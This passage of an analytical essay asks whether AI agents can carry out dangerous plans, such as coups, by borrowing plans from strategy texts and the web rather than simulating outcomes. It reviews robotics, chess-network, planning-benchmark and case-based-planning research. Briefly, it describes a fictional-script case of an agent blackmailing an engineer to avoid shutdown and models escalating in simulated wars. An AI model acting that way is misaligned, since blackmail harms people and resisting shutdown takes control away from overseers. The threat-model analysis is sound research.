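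This changes the second condition of the borrowed-plan reply, which was that the model has learned the plans in training. An agent with a web browser can borrow a plan it has never trained on, as long as it can understand the page. But the test shows only a simple kind of borrowing. The researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them easily from the summary, and picking out a fact from a paragraph is much easier than following a manual.

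Filtering works less well on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues found that other researchers' models, trained on text without toxic material, did not consistently resist attempts to make them misbehave. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a few documents that a filter can catch, whereas a disposition can arise without any precise knowledge. Tice and colleagues' filter did reduce bad choices, however, so filtering can affect dispositions too.

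Common procedures would probably also be hard to filter out because many texts demonstrate them. Removing Machiavelli from the corpus would do little to prevent manipulation if Hinton is right that examples of it appear throughout the web. Anthropic has studied an alternative to filtering that keeps dual-use knowledge in separate parts of a model, which developers can switch off. An agent that can search the web could presumably look up the knowledge whether it was filtered out or switched off.

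### Strategy texts

There is little direct evidence about strategy texts. The experiments above used school mathematics, biology and writing about AI, so applying their results to Clausewitz or a coup handbook takes some guesswork.

Models may well have learned the military planning procedure the way Cohere's models learned to calculate slopes. Manuals, textbooks and staff-college essays repeat the procedure with different armies and terrain, so a model should be able to produce a tidy set of courses of action for a new case. But unlike with the slope formula, a planner can follow the procedure perfectly and still produce a losing plan. Training on these texts teaches a model what a plan looks like, which is useful, but bad plans look much the same as good ones.

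Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact has to appear repeatedly in the training data before a model retains it, so a model may miss details that appear in only a few texts. It may, for example, retain the fact that plotters seize television stations but not that Colonel Canlas needed technicians. An agent can find this detail by searching for it, but it may overlook the need for technicians, as Canlas did.

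Fiction probably influences a model mainly through dispositions and scripts. A script here is the usual order of events in a certain kind of story, such as one in which a machine discovers it will be switched off, finds a secret and makes a threat. Stories can make a model more likely to begin such a sequence and can teach it what comes next, but the writer chose the next step to make a good scene, and nothing in training on the story corrects for that. A model that escalates in a simulated war may likewise be following the plots of war stories rather than any doctrine.

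That kind of borrowing is weaker than the reply requires, because it need not produce a plan that works, but it can still do harm. If an agent sends Kyle the threat because that is what happens next in the story, it has blackmailed him, even if he still switches it off.

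## Can stored plans replace looking ahead?

A borrowed plan is a stored answer. Somebody worked out what to do in one situation, and the agent retrieves that answer from its weights or a web page when a similar situation comes up. An agent with enough stored answers might never have to predict anything. Step 2 of the sceptic's argument, that planning for a new situation requires simulation, would then be false. Robotics researchers argued over this kind of design in the late 1980s.

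### A response for every situation

In 1987 the computer scientist Marcel Schoppers proposed giving robots *universal plans*. An ordinary plan lists steps in order, and it stops making sense when something unexpected happens halfway through. A universal plan is more like a table that lists an action for every situation the robot could be in. The robot reads its sensors, takes the action in the matching row, and reads its sensors again. A universal plan for the traveller to Paris would include a row for a taxi strike.

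Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), defined a universal plan as a function, or lookup table, that assigns each possible situation an action the robot can carry out immediately. "Think about what to do" does not count as an action, because a table with that entry would only be a way of calling a planner. He objected that the table grows exponentially with the number of sensors. If the robot has n sensors that each report yes or no, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. Ten sensors give 1,024 situations, and 30 give about a billion. Even a trip to the airport can involve more than 30 yes-or-no facts.

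An obvious response is to shorten the table. Ginsberg's main argument is that this usually can't work, and it goes by counting. Suppose the robot has a switches, one for each action, so that there are 2ᵃ ways to set them. Then there are (2ᵃ) to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans. Now suppose an engineer builds the robot's controller from g logic gates. Each gate is one of 16 types, and each of the 2g + a connections starts at one of g + n places, so there are at most

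16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ

different controllers. For there to be as many controllers as plans, g has to grow exponentially with n. So for most universal plans no small controller exists. Ginsberg adds that it doesn't help to simplify the actions, since even a controller that only decides whether to act needs about as many gates.

The weak point is the word "most", because most of the universal plans in this enormous set are ones nobody would want. A plan picked at random would have no pattern, and might send the traveller to the taxi rank on rainy Tuesdays and to the cellar on dry ones. If the right action depends on only three of the thirty facts, a table with eight rows can replace one with a billion. According to *Towards Efficient Universal* (2000), a later paper on universal plans, Schoppers defended his idea largely on the grounds that real planning problems are structured and that this structure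 allows compression.

The two men debated this in the winter 1989 issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 10, No. 4), and David Chapman joined in. Ginsberg had challenged the defenders of universal plans to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 362,880 situations. Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, describes a program called Blockhead that solves it efficiently. Ginsberg had already dismissed an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson because it relied on specially designed sensors, such as one that reports which block to move first in order to clear another. His objection was fair, because a sensor like that does much of the planning. But it also makes stored plans more plausible for a neural network, which can learn to compute useful features of a situation as well as how to act on them.

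Ginsberg also noticed that his argument could be used against his own position. A computer running a planning program is a collection of gates too, so if the counting argument applied to every problem, planning programs would also be impossible. He answered by appealing to the intuition that people can figure out what to do, at least in a fairly predictable world, so both sides rely on the world having structure.

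Ginsberg's baby example is a bigger problem for borrowed plans than his arithmetic. A robot is stacking two blocks, and a baby keeps moving the first one. A robot following a stored response would put the block back every time. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, and the choice might depend on whose baby it was, which nobody would have thought to include in the table of stored responses.

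He did not deny that a planner can prepare for all the likely contingencies, or even the "vaguely likely ones", but he claimed that the agent must then either replan when something unlikely happens or accept a permanent limit on what it can do. Strategy writing is also a store of plans for likely contingencies. It covers what has often happened to armies and plotters, and says much less about rare events. This gap matters more against an opponent than against a baby, because an opponent can deliberately look for the unlikely case.

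### Chess without searching

Chess is a good test of how far compression can go. Ginsberg used it as an example of a hopeless case, because moving one piece by one square can change which move is best. The strongest chess programs search by trying out a move, the possible replies and the replies to those, and comparing the resulting positions. This is simulation with a perfect world model, the rules of chess.

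In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether a neural network could learn the results of this search and then play without searching. They took 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion ratings, which would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the rating from the position and the move. To choose a move, the program has the network rate each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one.

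The largest network had 270 million weights, so it had to compress about 57 ratings into each weight. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It found the whole winning sequence in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers to the rest.

Its rating against other programs was only 2299, while Stockfish with the same thinking time as in the training data scored 2713. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between the network's ratings against people and against programs, including that people tend to resign in lost positions and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The study is now old, and the network is tiny compared with current language models, but it still shows that a network can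 compress the results of a great deal of looking ahead into something that plays well without an explicit search.

The network also sometimes drew or even lost games in which it had an overwhelming advantage. In such positions, many moves have a winning chance of close to 100%, so the ratings don't distinguish between them. The network might start one winning manoeuvre and then keep switching to others, because it has no record of what it was doing. The researchers had to bring Stockfish back in to choose among the top moves. So a table of good actions is not necessarily a plan, because the agent also has to follow the same course from one move to the next.

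Strategy texts are a much worse source than these ratings. Each rating came from a program that had looked ahead, and bad moves were rated as well as good ones. A history usually describes only what a commander did, and nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. Even in chess, a smaller network trained only on Stockfish's best moves solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for one trained on ratings of every move. This seems to be mainly because rating every move gives about 29 times as many examples. A chess position also fits into 77 characters that leave out almost nothing, whereas a history of a coup may leave out the television technicians. Chess also provided half a billion positions under identical rules, while there have been only a few hundred coups, in countries that differ a great deal.

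A large corpus has one advantage over a single teacher. Ruoss and colleagues thought their network was unlikely to beat Stockfish by much, since it only imitates Stockfish. But *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) cites research in which a network trained on many people's games played better than any of those people, because their individual mistakes cancelled out. A model might similarly combine the strengths of strategists who were each good at something different. This works best when many people have faced much the same situation, so it suits phishing emails much better than wars.

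Mészáros and colleagues tested what happens when the situation changes. They trained another network of 270 million weights to copy Stockfish's best moves in ordinary chess, then had it play two variants it had never seen. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture all of White's pieces instead of giving checkmate.

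The network made legal moves 99.4% of the time in Chess960 and 96% of the time in Horde, but its strategy was less reliable. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, it came last against a similar program. On Lichess, where it played people as well as programs, it was about as strong in Chess960 as in ordinary chess, but in Horde it was better than only 8.4% of players.

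The researchers suspect that unfamiliar starting positions hurt people's play as much as the network's, because people also rely on memorised openings, while Stockfish searches just as well from any position. If so, how well a borrowed plan works in a new situation depends partly on whether the opponent also relies on borrowed plans.

### Looking ahead inside the network

The chess network may have learned to look ahead internally rather than act as a compressed table, because "without search" only means that no separate program is trying out moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found look-ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, which also plays very well with its search switched off. Altering the network's internal activity on squares that would matter a few moves later changed its choice of move far more than altering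 the activity on other squares. In positions where Leela finds a single best line, a simple program trained to read this activity could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and found signs that it represents several possible sequences of moves at once. How far ahead the network looks depends heavily on the position.

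This internal look-ahead is not very reliable. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that, in the same kind of network, habits learned in training can override look-ahead that is working normally. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a position where White can give checkmate in one move. Leela's network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. The researchers trace the error to too much weight on a defensive consideration involving a pawn elsewhere on the board. A simple program that tried every legal move would have found the checkmate.

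These studies blur the distinction between retrieving stored plans and looking ahead, on which the debate about borrowed plans depends. A network trained on the results of planning can learn to do a little planning itself. Leela learned from games it played against itself using search, so the finding may not apply to language models, which learn from text. But neither a model's training nor its lack of a separate search program shows that it only retrieves stored answers.

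### Must a general agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, whatever its design or training.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem allows the agent a failure rate δ, which means that for every goal of up to n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

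The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose somebody wants to know how likely a taxi is to reach the airport on time. They give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then take 100 taxis of which at most k arrive on time
- press a blue button, then take 100 taxis of which more than k arrive on time.

If taxis are on time 70% of the time, a competent agent will press blue when k is 50 and red when k is 90. It will switch at about 70, and dividing that by 100 gives the probability. By repeating this for every state and action, an observer can reconstruct the whole world model without looking inside the agent. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two options are about equally likely, which makes the estimate less precise, but longer goals reduce the error.

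If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value when P = 0.5, the failure rate is 10% and goals have up to 101 sub-goals.

No real agent meets the condition on failure for every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a random artificial world. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a small average error when agents failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. The world was very simple, though, with only 20 states and five actions.

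The theorem does not cover agents that only care about what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect without its behavior revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem is also compatible with an agent being ignorant of rare events, because the estimate can have a large relative error when P is small. This matters for planning a coup, since a rare event may well be what ruins the plan.

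*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to surroundings they can't fully see. It also shows that an agent only needs to be good at choosing between two sequences. But Cifuentes's comments on the proof make the result look less impressive. In the version where the agent can't see everything, it can achieve the test goals by moving almost entirely at random after its first choice, so it only has to calculate the odds behind that choice correctly. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without realising it. If they referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world. Finally, real plans have deadlines, but the theorem sets no penalty for delay, and Cifuentes thinks adding one might make it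 false.

Richens and colleagues state the most important limit for the borrowed-plan debate, which is that the theorem proves the agent contains the information but not that it uses the information to plan. An enormous table listing the right button for every bet would also satisfy the theorem, because anyone could work out the probabilities from it. The result therefore shows that a general enough collection of stored answers contains the same information as a world model, but it does not show that a general agent simulates.

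An agent that adapts borrowed plans falls under the theorem if it can adapt them to almost any goal, and nearly as well as possible, at least in surroundings that fit the assumptions. Adapting a few plans to a few similar cases is clearly not enough. But the theorem is about new goals in the same surroundings, and adapting a plan often means pursuing an old goal in new surroundings. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt is closer to that case. An online explanation, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent must have learned what causes what if it keeps succeeding however someone interferes with its surroundings.

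Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose histories of coups show that plotters who hold the television station usually win. Holding the station may help them win, or it may be easy for plotters who are already winning. Which explanation is true doesn't matter in an ordinary coup, but it matters a lot when the station is unguarded and everyone gets their news elsewhere.

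Defenders of borrowing can't claim that an agent could adapt old plans to every task without knowing how the world works, and sceptics can't claim that an agent that does well at a very wide range of long tasks has no world model, even if it never uses one to plan. Defenders can still argue that a dangerous agent needs only one plan that works, which is a far weaker requirement than being good at nearly everything.

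People who build agents don't treat the theorem as settling the matter. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it and then argues that world modelling is "a crucial missing piece" for language-model agents. Both can be true if current agents are not yet general enough for the theorem to apply. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, leaves open whether models learn enough from text to plan reliably. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models can learn to predict the next state of a text-based environment and stay consistent over long stretches. But they needed sufficiently varied training on that task, and results depended on the environment's complexity.

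### Planning tests with the names scrambled

For several years, tests of planning supported the sceptics. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* in 2022, and later work reached similar conclusions about newer models. One common test asked a model to rearrange up to five blocks, with solutions of at most 16 steps. Models did badly, and they failed almost completely when researchers replaced the words with meaningless ones, as one would expect if the models had memorised examples.

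Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that this is no longer true. They took eight types of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for programs that plan by searching, and generated 360 new tasks, 45 of each type. The types include stacking blocks, moving packages by truck, and pushing boxes around a warehouse. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks, with plans more than 1,000 steps long.

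Each task is written in a formal language. For a delivery, the description lists which cities have roads between them, what must be true before a truck can drive, and what changes when it does. It also gives the package's starting point, Paris, and its destination, London. The models got this description, two solved examples from other types of problem and a list of common mistakes, but they could not use any tools. A separate program checked every plan and failed any that had a wrong step. The competing search programs had half an hour per task.

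In a second round, the researchers replaced every name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string. A search program doesn't use the meaning of the names, so its score stays the same.

| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (search program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (search program) | 227 | 227 |
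| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (search program) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best search program and solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were removed. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, about a quarter of its total, so it presumably relied much more on what the words mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the newest model compared, and scores rose quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so later models may well do better.

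A model could still recognise a familiar puzzle with the names removed. Corrêa and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before answering. It consistently identified four of the eight types, including the blocks and the warehouse, but never the other four. Removing the names lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 on the types it recognised and from 141 to 134 on those it didn't. If it had depended on remembering known puzzles, it should have lost many more tasks on the unrecognised types.

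The check could miss a model that recognises a puzzle without writing that down. But together with the random names, it is strong evidence that the model was doing more than looking up plans. Models also produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729. To get every step right in a world of meaningless names, a model has to keep track of what each action changes, which is what a world model does.

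Models still borrow some plans, though. For the block tasks, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from scratch, a general recipe that takes hardly any looking ahead. Models did best on types of task where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, one of these types, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, while the best search program solved 38. In Rovers, which involves managing limited resources, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. These results suggest that a capable model uses a recipe where it has one and otherwise works out a plan, which takes a lot of computation. Gemini wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, whereas the search programs usually needed only seconds on an ordinary processor.

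At least for worlds whose rules fit on a page, these results seriously weaken step 3 of the sceptic's argument, the claim that language models cannot simulate. LeCun could reply that he already makes an exception for manipulating symbols, and that nobody gives an agent complete rules for how a government or a suspicious engineer behaves. That reply is fair for coups but weaker for attacks on software, where an agent can often read the rules or discover them by trial and error.

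In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues separate two abilities that a planning score mixes together. They gave 11 models from three families 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions were about a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what will be true after one of them. Others were about the whole space of possibilities, such as which facts can never become true, whatever the agent does.

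The researchers then looked for the simplest statistical explanation of the right and wrong answers. The best one gave each model two separate abilities and multiplied them:

probability of a right answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities at judging steps and at judging what is reachable, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, being excellent at one ability can't make up for being poor at the other. Larger models were much better at judging steps, and longer reasoning also helped, but neither helped much with judging what is reachable.

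Someone who can judge steps but not what is reachable will make a series of sensible moves into a dead end. In the warehouse puzzle, pushing a box into a corner is legal, but the box can never come out. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 warehouse tasks, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu, which fits this pattern. However, the largest models Huang and colleagues tested had only 27 billion weights, and they acknowledge that bigger ones may differ. Corrêa and colleagues' results make that quite likely, since it is hard to see how a model could solve so many long tasks without any ability to detect dead ends, unless it relied mostly on recipes to avoid them too.

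Huang and colleagues' experiments also suggest how borrowing could help a weak planner. Models were right about 29% of the time when they had to name something unreachable themselves, but about 77% of the time when they only had to judge a suggested answer, a task where guessing would have given 50%. In another test, one model's accuracy rose from 57% to 70% when the researchers gave it a complete list of what could be reached. An incomplete list made its accuracy worse than having no list, and a list with errors lowered it further. Strategy texts can supply candidate plans in much the same way, but what they supply is nearly always incomplete.

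## What does it take to adapt an old plan to a new case?

When a strategy text supplies only part of a plan, the agent has to adapt it to the new case. This means finding a suitable plan, matching its parts to the new situation, detecting what no longer holds, repairing that, and checking that the repair has not broken something else. Finding and matching rely mostly on memory and comparison. The other steps all seem to involve working out what an action would lead to, so a sceptic would expect the agent to still need simulation for them.

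### Adapting recipes

Hammond (1986), in *Case-based Planning*, tested how much a planner could do from memory. He had it store plans that had worked and alter one of them for each new set of goals. For example, a planner with no plan for getting to London could start from its plan for getting to Paris. His program, CHEF, did this with recipes, mostly Szechwan ones.

To make a strawberry soufflé, CHEF retrieves a soufflé recipe it already has. A stored rule about fruit in soufflés adds two steps, pulping the strawberries and mixing them into the batter. CHEF runs the new recipe, and the soufflé falls. The program traces the failure to the pulping, which released 2.4 teaspoons of juice and upset the balance between liquid and whipped egg. CHEF has five stored remedies for failures of this kind, in which a side effect of one step upsets a balance that a later step needs:

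- replace the step that causes the side effect
- replace the step that needs the balance
- add a step alongside the later one, so that it works in spite of the problem
- add a step in between that removes the side effect, such as draining the juice
- add more of whatever is lacking, in this case whipped egg.

CHEF works out what each remedy would mean for this recipe, applies the best one and stores the result.

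CHEF tests recipes in a simulator, which is a set of rules about what cooking does to food. One rule makes crisp vegetables soggy if they fry for more than two minutes in a pan with liquid in it. Hammond writes that the simulation "does not correspond to a mental running of the plan", because it stands in for the real kitchen that CHEF didn't have. He therefore rejects the sceptic's reading, in which even a planner designed to work from memory seems to simulate its plans. The part of CHEF that alters recipes doesn't reason about causes and can't foresee the problems it creates. When it turned a recipe for stir-fried fish into one for shrimp, it put the shelling after the marinade, and CHEF detected only by running the recipe that the marinated shrimp were too slippery to shell.

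CHEF adapts plans by trial and feedback, but its simulated kitchen provides more feedback than a real one would. A real cook would see that the soufflé was flat, while CHEF also gets the simulator's record of which step caused which change and uses it to trace the failure to the strawberry juice. Without that record, CHEF would need its own knowledge of what makes a soufflé rise.

Hammond explains why the cause matters by criticising PANDORA, an earlier program by Robert Wilensky. PANDORA could work out that it would get wet if it fetched a newspaper in the rain, and then look up a way to stay dry, which was to wear a raincoat. But it did not use the cause of getting wet to choose the solution, so it would also have put on a raincoat to go into a flooded basement.

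Repairing a plan therefore takes causal knowledge, even when the plan can be tested just by cooking the dish. The same knowledge can be used for prediction. For example, the rule that frying in liquid makes broccoli soggy can explain why a dish turned out badly or predict that it will. An agent that knows enough such rules to repair most plans already has much of a world model, even if it never uses them to look ahead.

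CHEF does anticipate some failures by remembering earlier ones. After the soufflé falls, CHEF marks fruit and liquid as signs of trouble in a soufflé and can then look for a recipe that avoids it. After juice from the meat makes the broccoli soggy in beef with broccoli, it can also anticipate the same problem in chicken with snow peas. The borrowed-plan reply relies on this kind of foresight, where the warning comes from a past failure. But CHEF can only anticipate problems it has met before. A language-model agent could also learn from other people's failures, such as Colonel Canlas's lack of television technicians, if it recognised that its own case was similar.

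CHEF does much less to check its repairs. Hammond's list of repair phases goes from choosing a remedy to storing the recipe, with no second test in between. CHEF relies on remedies that are supposed to preserve the dish's other goals. This is reasonable when one person has written all the rules of the kitchen, but riskier otherwise.

### Getting to the airport during a taxi strike

The trip to Paris shows how much an agent could adapt a plan by trial and feedback. Suppose the colleague's plan for catching an eight o'clock flight has five steps, and the taxi drivers have since gone on strike.

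| Borrowed step | What the strike changes | What the traveller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pack the large suitcase | The traveller has to carry it up the station stairs | Trial: lift it, and repack if it is too heavy |
| Leave the office at five | Five may be too late | Prediction: estimate how long the journey will take today |
| Take a taxi to the airport | There are no taxis | Trial, if there is time: try the train, then the bus |
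| Check in the suitcase by seven | Nothing | Follow the old plan |
| Walk to the gate | The train may stop at a different terminal | Feedback: follow the signs |

Only the departure time clearly requires a prediction. The traveller could find out by trial and feedback whether five o'clock was too late, but only after check-in had closed. They would notice the other problems quickly and could usually fix them.

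The traveller could try to borrow this prediction too, by looking up the journey time in the railway timetable. But the timetable describes an ordinary day, and during a taxi strike the people who normally take taxis are on the train as well. The traveller has to anticipate this or find an account of the last strike. The traveller could also leave at two. With a margin that large, a rough prediction is good enough, though the traveller may spend three extra hours at the airport.

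Trial and feedback are harder to use against an opponent. If a guard spots a forged pass, the guard will be looking for forgeries the next time. Even deciding which steps are safe to try requires a small prediction about the consequences of failure.

### Is it easier to change a plan than to make one?

Even an agent that can simulate might prefer to adapt an old plan if this saved work. But Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that, in the worst case, modifying a plan is as hard as planning from scratch, even if the new goal differs from the old one in a single condition.

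Their result is about a very simple kind of planning. A situation is a set of conditions, each true or false. Each action requires certain conditions and makes others true or false. The planner knows all the rules, and nothing happens by chance. Even so, the general problem of finding a plan is *PSPACE-complete*, which in practice means that the time every known method takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

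If there were a fast method for changing a plan whenever the goal gained one condition, it could also be used to make plans from scratch. Someone could start with an empty plan and an empty goal, add the real goal's conditions one at a time, and use the method after each addition. A goal with twenty conditions would take twenty fast changes. This would be a fast way to make plans, which researchers believe is impossible. The proof measures speed against the size of the planning problem and ignores the length of the old plan, which could be enormous.

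Adapting an old plan can be even harder when the planner must keep as much of it as possible, which is called conservative modification. Nebel and Koehler constructed problems that are easy to plan from scratch but NP-complete to solve by conservative modification, so no known method can do this quickly for all of them. In these problems, the old plan contains two steps for every variable in a logic puzzle, one that erases "true" and one that erases "false". To reach the new goal while keeping as many steps as possible, the planner has to drop one step from each pair, and its choices have to solve the puzzle. A planner starting from scratch would use neither step, so it would not have to solve the puzzle.

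These worst cases leave out the main reason for reusing plans: similar problems often have similar solutions. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider, 2013) builds that assumption into the mathematics by keeping the old plan whole and allowing extra steps before and after it, to connect it to the new starting point and goal.

Limiting the number of different actions that the connecting steps could use made the problem tractable, but limiting the number of steps did not. This makes sense because each action sets certain conditions to fixed values, so only its last use can affect the outcome. With three actions, a sequence from a given starting point can end in at most 16 situations, however long it is.

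This advantage disappeared when de Haan and colleagues reused only the list of actions and ignored the situations the old plan had passed through. Liberatore concluded in *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* that adapting a specific plan is as hard as planning from scratch, but that storing additional information with the plan sometimes makes the work easier. A history that records the circumstances of each step should therefore be easier to adapt than a manual that only lists the steps.

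A planner can treat an old plan as a hint and ignore it if it doesn't help. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013) cites experiments in which modifying an old plan was somewhat more efficient on average than making a new one when the old and new problems were similar.

Nebel and Koehler's own experiments gave mixed results. In tasks with eight blocks to stack, one program never lost time by reusing a plan if the old and new tasks differed only in the number of blocks. When the blocks started in more varied arrangements, modifying a plan sometimes took more than five times as long as making a new one. Mapping was also slow because the program tried all 40,320 ways to match eight blocks with eight others. A second program always lost time by reusing plans for blocks but saved time on email tasks, where a message could not be matched with a mailbox. Most human plans are more like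 the email case because their parts have obviously different roles, as a guard and an alarm do.

Software for language-model agents can already reuse plans in a very simple way. Li, Wu and Tan (2025), in *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent*, estimate that about 30% of requests to personal assistants are identical or similar to earlier ones. In their example, GPT-4 takes about 24 seconds to plan how to book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing. If the next user wants to go from Changsha to Shanghai, the software strips the dates and cities from the request, finds an earlier request that matches the rest, and puts the new details into the old plan. This cut the delay by 93%. But the software compares only the wording of requests, so it would not detect a change in circumstances.

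### Finding a plan that fits

An agent has to think of an old plan before it can adapt it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this step by giving people a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The best-known solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

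Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but a large force would set off the mines on any of them. The general splits the army into small groups, which can pass safely, and sends them down different roads to reach the fortress at the same time.

In experiments of this kind, roughly 10% of people find the solution without the story, about 30% find it after reading the story, and about 75% find it if they are also told that the story may help. Davies (2003), summarizing the original study, gives 76% for one experiment. Most people can evidently use the story, but fewer than half of them think of it on their own. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint helped significantly.

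Adapting an old plan to a new case seems hard largely because the subject changes. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in fields such as statistics and programming often use one example problem to solve another. They do this much less often when the problems come from different fields and look different.

Mapping the story onto the puzzle also takes some thought. The rays correspond to the army, but the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would themselves destroy the tissue. The puzzle also doesn't mention that there are many paths to the tumour. The two problems match well only in more abstract terms, as cases where a direct attack at full strength is impossible. Novick and Holyoak (1991) observed that research on analogy had concentrated on how people retrieve, map and learn from old problems, and they treated adapting the old solution as a further process that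 needed study.

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as college students, or better, on several kinds of analogy problem, such as working out what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried such problems with the alphabet in a different order. The GPT models they tested did much worse, while people still did well. Those models are now several generations old, so neither result is strong evidence about current ones.

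The tumour puzzle would be a poor test today because psychology textbooks print it alongside the general's story and the answer. The planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised half of the puzzle types when the names were scrambled, so it could sometimes identify a familiar problem under unfamiliar names, at least when it had the complete rules.

Developers can also give an agent the hint that people needed by instructing it to search for similar cases before it plans. The agent may then find too many precedents and have to choose between them, a familiar problem in foreign policy. *CBR in Context* (Leake, 1996) quotes a journalist's observation that people had asked "Another Vietnam?" about American involvement in Bosnia, Somalia and Haiti.

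In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the precedents that American leaders used when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Khong found that the Korean War had the most influence. In Korea, too, a communist north had attacked a non-communist south, and American intervention had saved the south. Because China had entered the Korean War, the leaders also worried that it might enter this one, which Khong thinks helps explain why they escalated gradually.

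George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Korea had a fairly stable government and had faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had a weak government and faced a guerrilla war. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but his colleagues found reasons to dismiss it. Khong concludes that leaders often choose precedents for their surface similarities and then keep them despite contrary evidence.

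Johnson's advisers easily found a precedent and mapped it onto Vietnam, but they gave too little weight to how the two cases differed. Schlieffen had a similar problem with Cannae. Ball found the differences without simulation, by comparing Vietnam with the precedent, and a language model could probably list such differences very well. Judging which ones matter is harder. Vietnam also differed in climate and colonial history, and deciding that its weak government mattered more requires some idea of what makes an intervention succeed.

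### Revising a plan as obstacles appear

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models revise plans when they discover obstacles one at a time. The benchmark has 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task has a hidden list of constraints, about 41 on average in the main test. Some constraints concern the surroundings, such as having no iron in the house, and others concern the user's preferences, such as avoiding tools that produce a lot of heat.

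The model proposes a plan and receives as feedback only the constraints that the plan violates. It then revises the plan and tries again. The attempt ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, when the model runs out of turns, or when two consecutive turns produce no new violations, which usually means the model is repeating old mistakes.

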